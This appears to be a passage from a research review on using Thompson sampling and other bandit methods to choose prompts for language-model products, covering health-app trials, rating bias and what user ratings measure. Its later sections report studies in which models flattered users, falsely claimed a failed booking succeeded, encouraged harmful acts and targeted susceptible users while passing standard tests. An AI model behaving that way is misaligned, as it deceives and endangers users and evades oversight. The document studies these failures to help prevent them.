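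The advertising test used real visitors, pages and advertisements, but a formula generated the clicks. Thompson sampling had a regret of 3.8 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for the best UCB setting, 5.0 percent for the greedy rule and 32 percent for random choice. The formula had the same logistic form as the learner's model, so the experiment did not test how the methods perform when the model doesn't match how people click. Chapelle and Li suggest that the greedy rule did so well because the changing visitors and pages made it try different advertisements anyway.

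Only the news test used real clicks. For a week in June 2009, Yahoo showed some visitors a random article from a pool of about 20, which produced 34 million records. Researchers can test a learning algorithm on such records by having it pick an article for each visit. If it picks the one the visitor saw, they count whether the visitor clicked. Otherwise, they skip the record. UCB did well when feedback arrived after ten minutes, but its click rate dropped sharply with longer delays. With an hour's delay, Thompson sampling did significantly better. The test shows that Thompson sampling can learn from real people's clicks, but not how people would respond to weeks of articles chosen by the algorithm, because these visitors saw random ones.

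### Walking suggestions

Some trials of health apps have used Thompson sampling to make live decisions for users. The task resembles choosing how a language model talks, because a small controller has to learn from a few hundred noisy responses per person. HeartSteps, a series of health app trials that began in 2015, uses an app that encourages people to walk. Five times a day, an algorithm decides whether to send a suggestion suited to the moment.

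The first version sent suggestions to 37 adults for six weeks, with a fixed probability of 30 percent. People got used to them. By day 29 the suggestions no longer had a detectable effect, according to *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018).

*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the second version of HeartSteps, which uses a form of linear Thompson sampling to decide when to send suggestions. The reward is the logarithm of the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. Each person has a separate posterior, which starts from the first trial's data and is updated every night. HeartSteps sends a suggestion with the probability that it increases the reward by more than a threshold, whereas standard Thompson sampling would use a threshold of zero. The threshold represents the harm that one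 more message may do to later responses. It depends on a running count of recent messages, in which each message loses half its weight in just under three days.

The design also keeps the probability of sending between 10 and 80 percent, however confident the algorithm is. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives the range as 20 to 80 percent for the trial data it analyses.

In a pilot with eight people, the average step count after each decision time was 125 higher than in the first week, when the app sent nothing. The pilot had no comparison group, so the rise could have had other causes, such as the season or the novelty of the app. The algorithm also adapted slowly when one person's strong initial response faded, taking about six days to start sending fewer suggestions.

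Ghosh and colleagues later examined data from 91 users to test whether the algorithm had learned anything about them. A chart of its estimates can appear to show learning when the pattern is only due to chance. They therefore simulated each user as if suggestions had no effect, and ran the algorithm on these simulated users 500 times.

Of the 63 real users with enough data, 17 had an estimated benefit that was positive at least 90 percent of the time. None of the 500 simulated trials produced that many, so the algorithm had probably found a real benefit for a good number of people. It also seemed to have learned that suggestions work better at times of day when a person's walking has been steady. This pattern appeared in 39 of 60 users, again more than in any simulation. The designers had also expected the amount of app use to matter, but the evidence for this was no stronger than chance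 would produce.

HeartSteps provides much weaker evidence about health. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists 59, 60 and 79 participants in the second, third and fourth HeartSteps trials, which lasted six to twelve months per person. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the protocol for a year-long HeartSteps trial, describes a single group in which everyone gets the app. Because the app randomises each suggestion, researchers can measure a suggestion's effect over the next half hour. They can't tell whether people ended up healthier than they would have without the app or with suggestions sent at random.

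### Toothbrushing prompts

Oralytics uses a sensor-equipped toothbrush and an app to improve brushing among people at risk of dental disease. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants, each for 70 days. A storage error made the data of seven participants unusable.

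The algorithm decided twice a day whether to send an encouraging prompt, but it did not choose the timing. Prompts went out before the brushing times that participants had given at the start, and *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) notes that these times never changed. The reward was a measure of brushing quality in seconds, adjusted for the likely effect of a prompt on later behaviour. The algorithm made only 140 decisions per person, so it pooled everyone's data in one model and updated it once a week.

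Trella and colleagues applied the same kind of check as Ghosh and colleagues to 16 situations. The algorithm had learned that a prompt helps in the evening if the person has been brushing poorly, has had few prompts and did not open the app the day before. It had also learned that a prompt does not help in the morning if the person already brushes almost ideally and has had several prompts. In a third situation, a morning after poor brushing and several prompts, the algorithm's estimate rose steadily, which looked like learning, but simulations with no real effect produced the same pattern.

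Pooling made little difference in a simulation based on the trial data. Average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 seconds when the algorithm learned about each person separately.

The trial's main health analyses were to be published separately. A follow-up trial, listed in Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, is due to enrol 230 people and finish in September 2027. Everyone will get the toothbrush and an app that records brushing, but only one group will get personalised coaching. The comparison will therefore test the coaching as a whole, so a good result would not show that Thompson sampling was better than sending the same prompts at random.

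A much larger trial did compare messages chosen by a learning algorithm with random messages, though the algorithm was epsilon-greedy, not Thompson sampling. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to no messages, random messages, messages based on a survey, or messages chosen by the algorithm, and analysed 7,711 of these users. After one month, the algorithm's group walked 218 more steps a day than the group with random messages. At the planned end point of two months, it walked 210 more steps a day than the group without messages, but its lead over the random and survey-based groups was no longer statistically significant.

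This trial is the best available reason not to credit a learning algorithm with the benefit of simply sending messages. However, it is not a clean test of learning, because the description of the algorithm is inconsistent. The algorithm may have picked messages at random either 20 to 30 percent of the time or 70 to 80 percent. At the higher figure, its group would have received mostly random messages too.

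### Language-model products

Very few published trials have tested Thompson sampling with users of language-model products. Companies now have tools for running adaptive experiments on live traffic, but these tools do not necessarily use Thompson sampling, and their developers seldom report how the experiments affected users.

TensorZero's *Bandits in your LLM Gateway* describes software that divides requests between prompts and models, and can learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It uses Track-and-Stop instead of Thompson sampling, and aims to identify the best option as quickly as possible. In simulations, it needed 37 percent less time than an even split. TensorZero also tested it on extracting names from text, but scored the results against known answers, without involving users. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) covers a similar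 product for comparing versions of an agent on live traffic, but doesn't name an adaptive rule or report outcomes.

*Using LLMs to improve RL policies in personalized health adaptive interventions* (Karine and Marlin, 2025) uses Thompson sampling to propose messages, and a language model blocks a message if the person has written something like "I twisted my ankle". This improved results, but the participants were simulated. The tests of the Ash chatbot described earlier had real users but were ordinary A/B tests. Chadderwala's life-sciences agent used Thompson sampling with ratings from an unspecified number of people. None of these is a randomised trial in which Thompson sampling chose a language model's behaviour for real users and the researchers measured how those users fared.

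### Why ordinary averages mislead

When Thompson sampling chooses the prompts in such a trial, the share of a prompt's ratings that are thumbs up tends to understate how well the prompt did.

Suppose prompts A and B each please 50 percent of customers. A company tries each prompt in one conversation, then uses Thompson sampling with flat priors to choose the prompt for the third.

| A's first rating | Chance that A comes third | A's expected average afterwards |
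|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 2/3 | 83.3% |
| Thumbs down | 1/3 | 8.3% |

Both first ratings are equally likely, so A's average is expected to be 45.8 percent, not 50. If the first rating is good, A will probably get a second, which on average pulls its score back towards the true value. If the first rating is bad, A will probably not be shown again, and its score stays at zero. Over longer runs, the same happens to any prompt that the learner drops after unlucky early ratings.

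Ordinary confidence intervals are also unreliable, because they are calculated as if the number of ratings didn't depend on the ratings themselves. Raw averages are not a fair measurement, but the learner doesn't need a correction to choose its next prompt. If its prior and model are right, its posterior is right too, regardless of why each prompt was shown.

One remedy is to weight each rating by the inverse of the probability that the learner would show that prompt. Over the $T$ conversations in which A had some chance of appearing, the estimate is

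$$\hat\theta_A=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbf 1\{x_t=A\}\,r_t}{\pi_t},$$

where $r_t$ is the rating, $\pi_t$ is the probability of showing A, and the indicator $\mathbf 1\{x_t=A\}$ is 1 if A was shown and 0 otherwise. After a thumbs down in the example, A has a 1/3 chance of coming third, so a rating counts three times if it does. The third conversation then contributes $\frac13\times3\times0.5=0.5$ on average, which is correct. The same holds after a thumbs up, so the bias disappears.

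This estimate can be very noisy. If A has a 1 percent chance of appearing, a single thumbs up counts as 100. If A's approval rate is 50 percent, the company would then need about 22 times as many conversations to get the same precision as with a 20 percent chance. Liao and colleagues set minimum probabilities partly for this reason. The company must also store the probability behind each choice, and the method doesn't work for UCB, which shows a prompt with probability 0 or 1.

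HeartSteps builds a related correction into its learning. When the probability of sending a suggestion is 70 percent, a sent suggestion enters the model as $1-0.7=0.3$ and a withheld one as $0-0.7=-0.7$. These values average zero in every situation, so a mistake in the model of how much people walk without suggestions doesn't bias the estimated effect of suggestions, as long as the model of that effect is right.

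A company that wants to check its results every day can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed to all contain the true value with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. TensorZero displays such intervals and uses a separate test to decide when to stop, which limits the risk of declaring the wrong winner however often someone checks. But on any given day, the intervals are wider than ordinary ones.

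Pooled trials can also be hard to reproduce. If prompts have no effect in some situation, the probability that they help does not converge as data accumulate, so one run of the trial might end up sending prompts nearly always and another hardly ever. Oralytics therefore uses a smooth curve to convert the size of the drawn effect into a sending probability, rather than only checking whether the effect is above zero. As the posterior narrows around zero, this probability approaches the same value in every run. Simulations in *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) support such smooth rules.

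### Who bears the cost of exploration

When an assistant learns separately about each user, a user who gets a poor answer may get better ones later. HeartSteps works this way. In Oralytics, people joined gradually and shared one model, so data from early participants mainly helped later ones. When a company tests prompts on its customers, some may never return to benefit from what it learns.

With a minimum probability, the algorithm keeps sending suggestions even to someone they don't help. Over 90 days with five decisions a day, a 10 percent minimum means at least 45 suggestions on average for someone who is always available, and a 20 percent minimum means at least 90. In the HeartSteps pilot, the algorithm's estimate of the suggestions' effect on one participant fell below zero, yet the probability of sending one stayed between 20 and 40 percent. Liao and colleagues concluded that this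 was probably too high.

A conservative bandit limits the losses from trying new prompts by never letting total performance fall too far below that of a known alternative. Suppose 60 percent of customers approve of the current prompt's responses, and the company requires total expected approvals to be at least 95 percent of what this prompt alone would receive, which means an average approval rate of at least 57 percent. The algorithm uses Thompson sampling as usual, but it tries a new prompt only if the total would meet this requirement even under a pessimistic estimate of that prompt's approval rate.

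- With no evidence, the pessimistic estimate is 0 percent, so the new prompt can have at most one conversation in 20.
- Once the company is confident that the new prompt pleases at least 50 percent, it can have 30 percent of conversations.
- From 57 percent, there is no limit.

The limit slows learning, which delays the benefit if the new prompt is better. It also protects only the total across customers, so if the new prompt is awful, the one customer in 20 who gets it is no better off. A stricter rule would exclude any prompt whose expected approval is below 57 percent. But an untried prompt with a flat prior has an expected approval of 50 percent, so it would never be tried unless evidence from similar prompts or simulated users first raised that estimate.

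A company also has to decide how much its current customers should give up to benefit later ones. Thompson sampling mostly benefits people using the product during the experiment. TensorZero chose Track-and-Stop because its customers usually want to find the best version and then use it for everyone, and because Thompson sampling gives closely matched versions too little traffic to tell them apart with confidence.

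Thompson sampling can need far more conversations than an even split to measure a worse prompt's approval rate. Suppose two prompts please 70 and 60 percent of customers. Measuring the worse prompt's approval rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,000 ratings of it. An even split collects them in about 2,000 conversations, while Thompson sampling would need about ten billion at the long-run rate given by the Lai-Robbins bound. Showing the worse prompt 1,000 times loses about 100 approvals under either method, but with an even split the whole loss falls on the first 2,000 customers. An even split may be reasonable if the result will improve a product for millions of people and the worse prompt is only a bit dull, but it is much harder to justify if the worse prompt gives bad medical advice.

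## What user ratings measure

The regret bounds define success by user ratings, so they can hold even if the prompt with the most thumbs up leaves its users worse off. Whether it does depends on which users give ratings and what they respond to when they rate.

### Better work, lower ratings

In the Microsoft Research experiment *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 American workers wrote two professional briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, 153 of them used a version that made them plan before it wrote a draft. They had to enter their message, audience and purpose, and then choose among options for the argument, the structure and the points to address. The other 144 used an ordinary chat window next to a document. Everyone used the ordinary version for the second brief.

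| Measure | Effect of the planning version |
|---|---|
| Quality of the first brief | +0.29 standard deviations |
| Quality of the second brief | +0.21 standard deviations |
| Rated helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | −0.34 |
| Feeling of control, from 1 to 5 | −0.25 |
| Mental load, from 1 to 10 | +0.75 |
| Time spent on the first brief | 28 minutes instead of 16 |
| Share who could name their first topic three days later | 65% instead of 46% |

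A typical first brief from the planning group was better than about 61 percent of the others. A language model graded the briefs with their formatting removed. Human raters read 107 of the briefs with the participants' formatting and found a larger advantage.

A learner given only the helpfulness ratings would choose the ordinary version. With a flat prior, it would already give that version more than a 99.9 percent chance of being better. The workers may reasonably have minded that the planning version took them nearly twice as long. But they rated it immediately after the first brief, before they had written a better second one. The benefit to memory is less certain, because only 159 people answered the later survey and they only had to name the topic.

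Giving users extra work doesn't always lower ratings. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), users of one assistant for a time-critical task had to work out for themselves what its alerts referred to. They rated it helpful in 92.9 percent of scenes, while users of a baseline assistant rated theirs helpful in 83.8 percent, and the gap widened over the session. They also found the task no more taxing than the baseline users did. Ratings may therefore depend more on how hard the work feels than on how much of it the user does.

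A product can also get high ratings without achieving its purpose. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of AI help with gratitude writing, people who liked more of the assistant's suggestions also reported a better user experience, with a correlation of 0.33. Likes had no significant relationship with well-being or with how much people felt in charge of their writing.

### The prompt that users liked least

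Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four fixed versions of a GPT-5.4-mini assistant, much as a controller would. One system prompt asked for accuracy and independent judgment, delivered respectfully, another for gentle agreement, and a third for agreement even at the expense of the facts. The fourth version had no added prompt. In a benchmark test, a simulated user kept pushing the model towards wrong answers. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one version and rated it on five-point scales.

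| System prompt | Correct answers under pressure | Satisfaction compared with the accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.9% | – |
| None added | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Gentle agreement | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Strong agreement | 8.7% | +0.52 |

People also found the accuracy prompt less respectful than the other three. A learner that maximised satisfaction would drop it first. It would then have little basis for choosing among the remaining versions, because their ratings didn't differ significantly, even though one of them gave up nearly every correct answer under pressure. An ordinary knowledge test would not have shown the difference either, since all four versions scored 53 to 54 percent on questions asked without pressure.

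The experiment doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the policy questions had no right answer and Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in a different task. They also couldn't separate agreement from tone, so a warmer prompt that was just as accurate might have done well. In a second study, 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on emails, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably. So on easy tasks, the accuracy prompt may annoy people without helping them.

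People's stated values do not reliably predict their ratings. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen and Zheng (2026) compared the priorities people stated in a survey with the answers they rated highly. Ratings were at least as closely related to length, formatting and the wording of refusals, none of which the survey mentioned, as to textual signs of the qualities it did ask about. If one prompt tends to produce longer answers than another, a learner comparing the two may be measuring a preference for length.

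### When companies train on ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training's reward signals. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It presented this as an early assessment and did not estimate how much of the problem came from the ratings.

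OpenAI's decision to launch the update is closer to what a controller does than its use of the ratings to retrain the model, since a controller never retrains the model. Before the release, the company tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the product. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its launch process and went by the users' response. Thompson sampling with the old and new models as its two arms would have learned from the same kind of data, and would probably have moved traffic to the new model.

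In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. They used KTO, which makes answers with a thumbs up more likely and those with a thumbs down less likely. In one scenario, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and the model learned to encourage them.

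When only 2 percent of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model also learned to identify those users from cues in their background information and gave the others appropriate advice. It then scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Adding safety data did little to stop the harmful answers, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some scenarios, but in the booking scenario the model stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking instead.

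Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the results don't show how many real people would reward them. Neither they nor OpenAI used Thompson sampling. Both cases are evidence about user ratings, which would affect any algorithm that learned from them, and about training methods that can produce behaviour nobody specified.

### What a fixed list of prompts changes

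A controller can only choose among prompts that people have written, so its developer can remove the most flattering one. The controller can't then develop a subtler form of flattery, as a model in training might. The system loses this protection if it writes new prompts in response to ratings.

Reviewing the prompts is not enough, because a harmless instruction can lead to false answers. A language model told to be upbeat, for example, may sometimes report a failed booking as a success. If users rate the false report highly, the learner will favour the prompt that leads to it most often. Reviewers need to read samples of the answers each prompt produces, including answers to vulnerable users and answers given after a tool has failed.

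The targeting can carry over almost unchanged if the controller learns separately about each user. Suppose 98 percent of users approve of 70 percent of a candid prompt's answers and 55 percent of a flattering prompt's, while the other 2 percent approve of 50 and 90 percent, respectively. A learner that picks one prompt for everyone settles on the candid one, which averages 69.6 percent approval against 55.7 for the flattering one. If the learner keeps separate counts for each user, it gives the 2 percent the flattering prompt. By the measure behind the Lai-Robbins bound, about six ratings of the candid prompt from such a user are enough to give 20 to 1 odds that the user likes it less than the flattering one. Overall approval rises to 70.4 percent, so a company that watches only the average sees a small improvement.

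The company would notice the problem only by looking at which users get which prompt. It could also leave the flattering prompt off the list, or use one prompt for everyone in sensitive areas such as mental health and give up the benefits of personalisation there.

### How far people agree

People would still disagree even if all ratings were honest and nobody rewarded flattery. In the check on TutorDuel's simulated students, two people who each judged which answer a described student would prefer agreed about 70 percent of the time.

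Agreement at that level could mean that everyone has the same taste but picks against it 18 percent of the time, or that 82 percent of people always want one answer and 18 percent always want the other. In both cases, two people agree with probability $0.82^2+0.18^2\approx0.70$. One prompt suits everyone in the first case, but in the second it fails the same 18 percent of users every time. A single choice from each person can't distinguish the two, so a company needs repeated choices from the same people to know whether personalisation is worth attempting.

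There is good evidence that tastes differ. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 survey of 1,500 people in 75 countries, who rated over 8,000 conversations with 21 language models. Model rankings varied by person, group and context, and average scores hid the preferences of minority groups.

### Who leaves a rating

Most users never rate a response. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers gave a thumbs up or down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 percent, and in about 2 percent of conversations. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites feedback rates of 0.5 to 5 percent for deployed language-model products.

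Developers in the Google sample therefore left an average of about half a rating each in nine weeks. At that pace, collecting the 24 choices that each simulated student makes in TutorDuel would take nearly eight years. A controller that learns about each user from voluntary ratings alone will learn almost nothing. Pooling ratings across users provides far more data. At the same rate, a product with 100,000 conversations a day would get ratings in about 2,000 of them.

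Nam and colleagues found more feedback in developers' next messages. A language model detected approval or annoyance in about 8 percent of turns, and its labels matched human judgment in 75 percent of a sample. Negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports a similar pattern in public chat logs, where later messages often contain negative feedback and rarely contain praise. Users probably complain more than they praise because complaining can get them a better answer.

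*Ask More, Hear Less* (2026) notes that online reviews cluster at the positive end of the scale on most platforms, and that self-selection makes the average rating a biased estimate of quality. By contrast, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) warns that in thumbs data from the assistant Claude, conversations with ratings may over-represent problematic ones. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the product and how it collects feedback.

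The bias can be large. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* simulates dissatisfied users who are up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. At a ratio of ten, a product that satisfies 62.5 percent of its users would appear to satisfy 14 percent. If the bias is the same for every prompt, it doesn't change their ranking, as in the earlier example of missing ratings.

Differences in how often users rate conversations on each topic can reverse the ranking, even when satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond. Suppose half of all conversations are about coding and half are about personal problems, and people who ask about coding leave ratings ten times as often as people who ask about personal problems.

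| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in coding | 80% | 70% |
| Approval in personal advice | 40% | 70% |
| True average | 60% | 70% |
| Average among the ratings | 76% | 70% |

A learner that pools these ratings settles on A, which most people with personal problems dislike. The company can correct this by estimating approval for each topic and weighting each estimate by that topic's share of conversations. Better still, it can give the learner the topic as context, so that coders get A and everyone else gets B. Neither correction helps if dissatisfied users stay silent more often with one prompt than with another.

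### What a thumb refers to

Frik and colleagues studied feedback tools with the online marketplace eBay. They inspected 40 products with generative AI features, eight of which had no way to give feedback. They also had 24 eBay staff evaluate existing tools and watched 13 eBay users try a prototype.

Some users thought a thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to the text the AI had just written, while others thought it applied to the whole feature. When a response included both text and recommended listings, some thought they were rating only the listings. A controller that chooses the tone of the text would then raise or lower its estimate of a prompt based on what users thought of the listings.

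Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also miss some of the worst failures. When an answer seemed harmful, several users didn't rate it and instead looked for a way to report the problem or contact support. If those reports go to another department, a prompt that occasionally produces dangerous advice keeps its good average rating. The company should connect reports to the controller's records and suspend a prompt after a serious report, without waiting for its ratings to fall.

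Users found five-star ratings unclear and more detailed than necessary. They preferred thumbs followed by a short list of reasons and an optional comment. The reasons help a learner identify which choice to update. For example, a thumbs down for tone is evidence about the style, while one for a wrong fact may have more to do with the search tool. Frik and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback on particular parts of a system worked better than feedback on the whole output, and a mix of several kinds worked best. Their own study had few users, who acted out imagined problems, so it is better for identifying misunderstandings than for estimating how common they are.

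### Better signals

One remedy is to measure later outcomes. After the failed update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Later measures can include benefits that a user doesn't notice at the time, but they are slow and expensive. About half of the workers in the Microsoft experiment didn't answer the follow-up survey three days later, despite the chance of a £30 reward.

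Outcomes also vary widely between people. An 80 percent chance, the usual standard, of detecting a quality gain of 0.29 standard deviations requires about 190 graded briefs for each version. A controller could never collect that many from one user. But a company with six prompts could periodically grade about 1,140 tasks across all its users to check whether the prompts with the best ratings also get the best results. This is feasible because the list of prompts is short and stable.

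Continued use is the easiest later outcome to record, but rewarding it is risky. *Who's in Charge?* describes people who compulsively consulted Claude about everyday decisions and kept coming back even though they had said they wanted to act independently. A learner that maximised return visits would get its highest rewards from these users.

Another remedy is to combine several signals, but someone has to decide how much weight each one gets. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, with both measures on a scale from 0 to 1, the accuracy prompt scored 0.22 higher than no added prompt on correct answers under pressure and 0.16 lower on satisfaction. It gets the higher combined score only if accuracy has more than about 42 percent of the weight, and collecting more ratings can't determine whether it should. Adding signals can also dilute an important one, as in OpenAI's update.

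A company can avoid some of this by setting a minimum accuracy. It tests every prompt under pressure, drops those below the minimum, and uses ratings only to choose among the rest. With a minimum of 75 percent, only one of the four versions in the experiment would have passed, leaving the controller nothing to choose between. The list would need several accurate prompts that differ in warmth, length or directness, which users' ratings should help decide.

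The controller can also show users which style it has chosen and let them change it. One explicit request helps a lot when the controller would otherwise get half a rating every nine weeks. Chen and Zheng found that what people wrote about length did match their ratings. Those who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight. The control has to be simple, because the Microsoft team's planning panels gave people more choices but left them feeling less in control. A small label such as "short answers", with a way to switch, would let users correct a wrong guess immediately. It would help less with flattery, since someone who enjoys it may see the label and leave it on.
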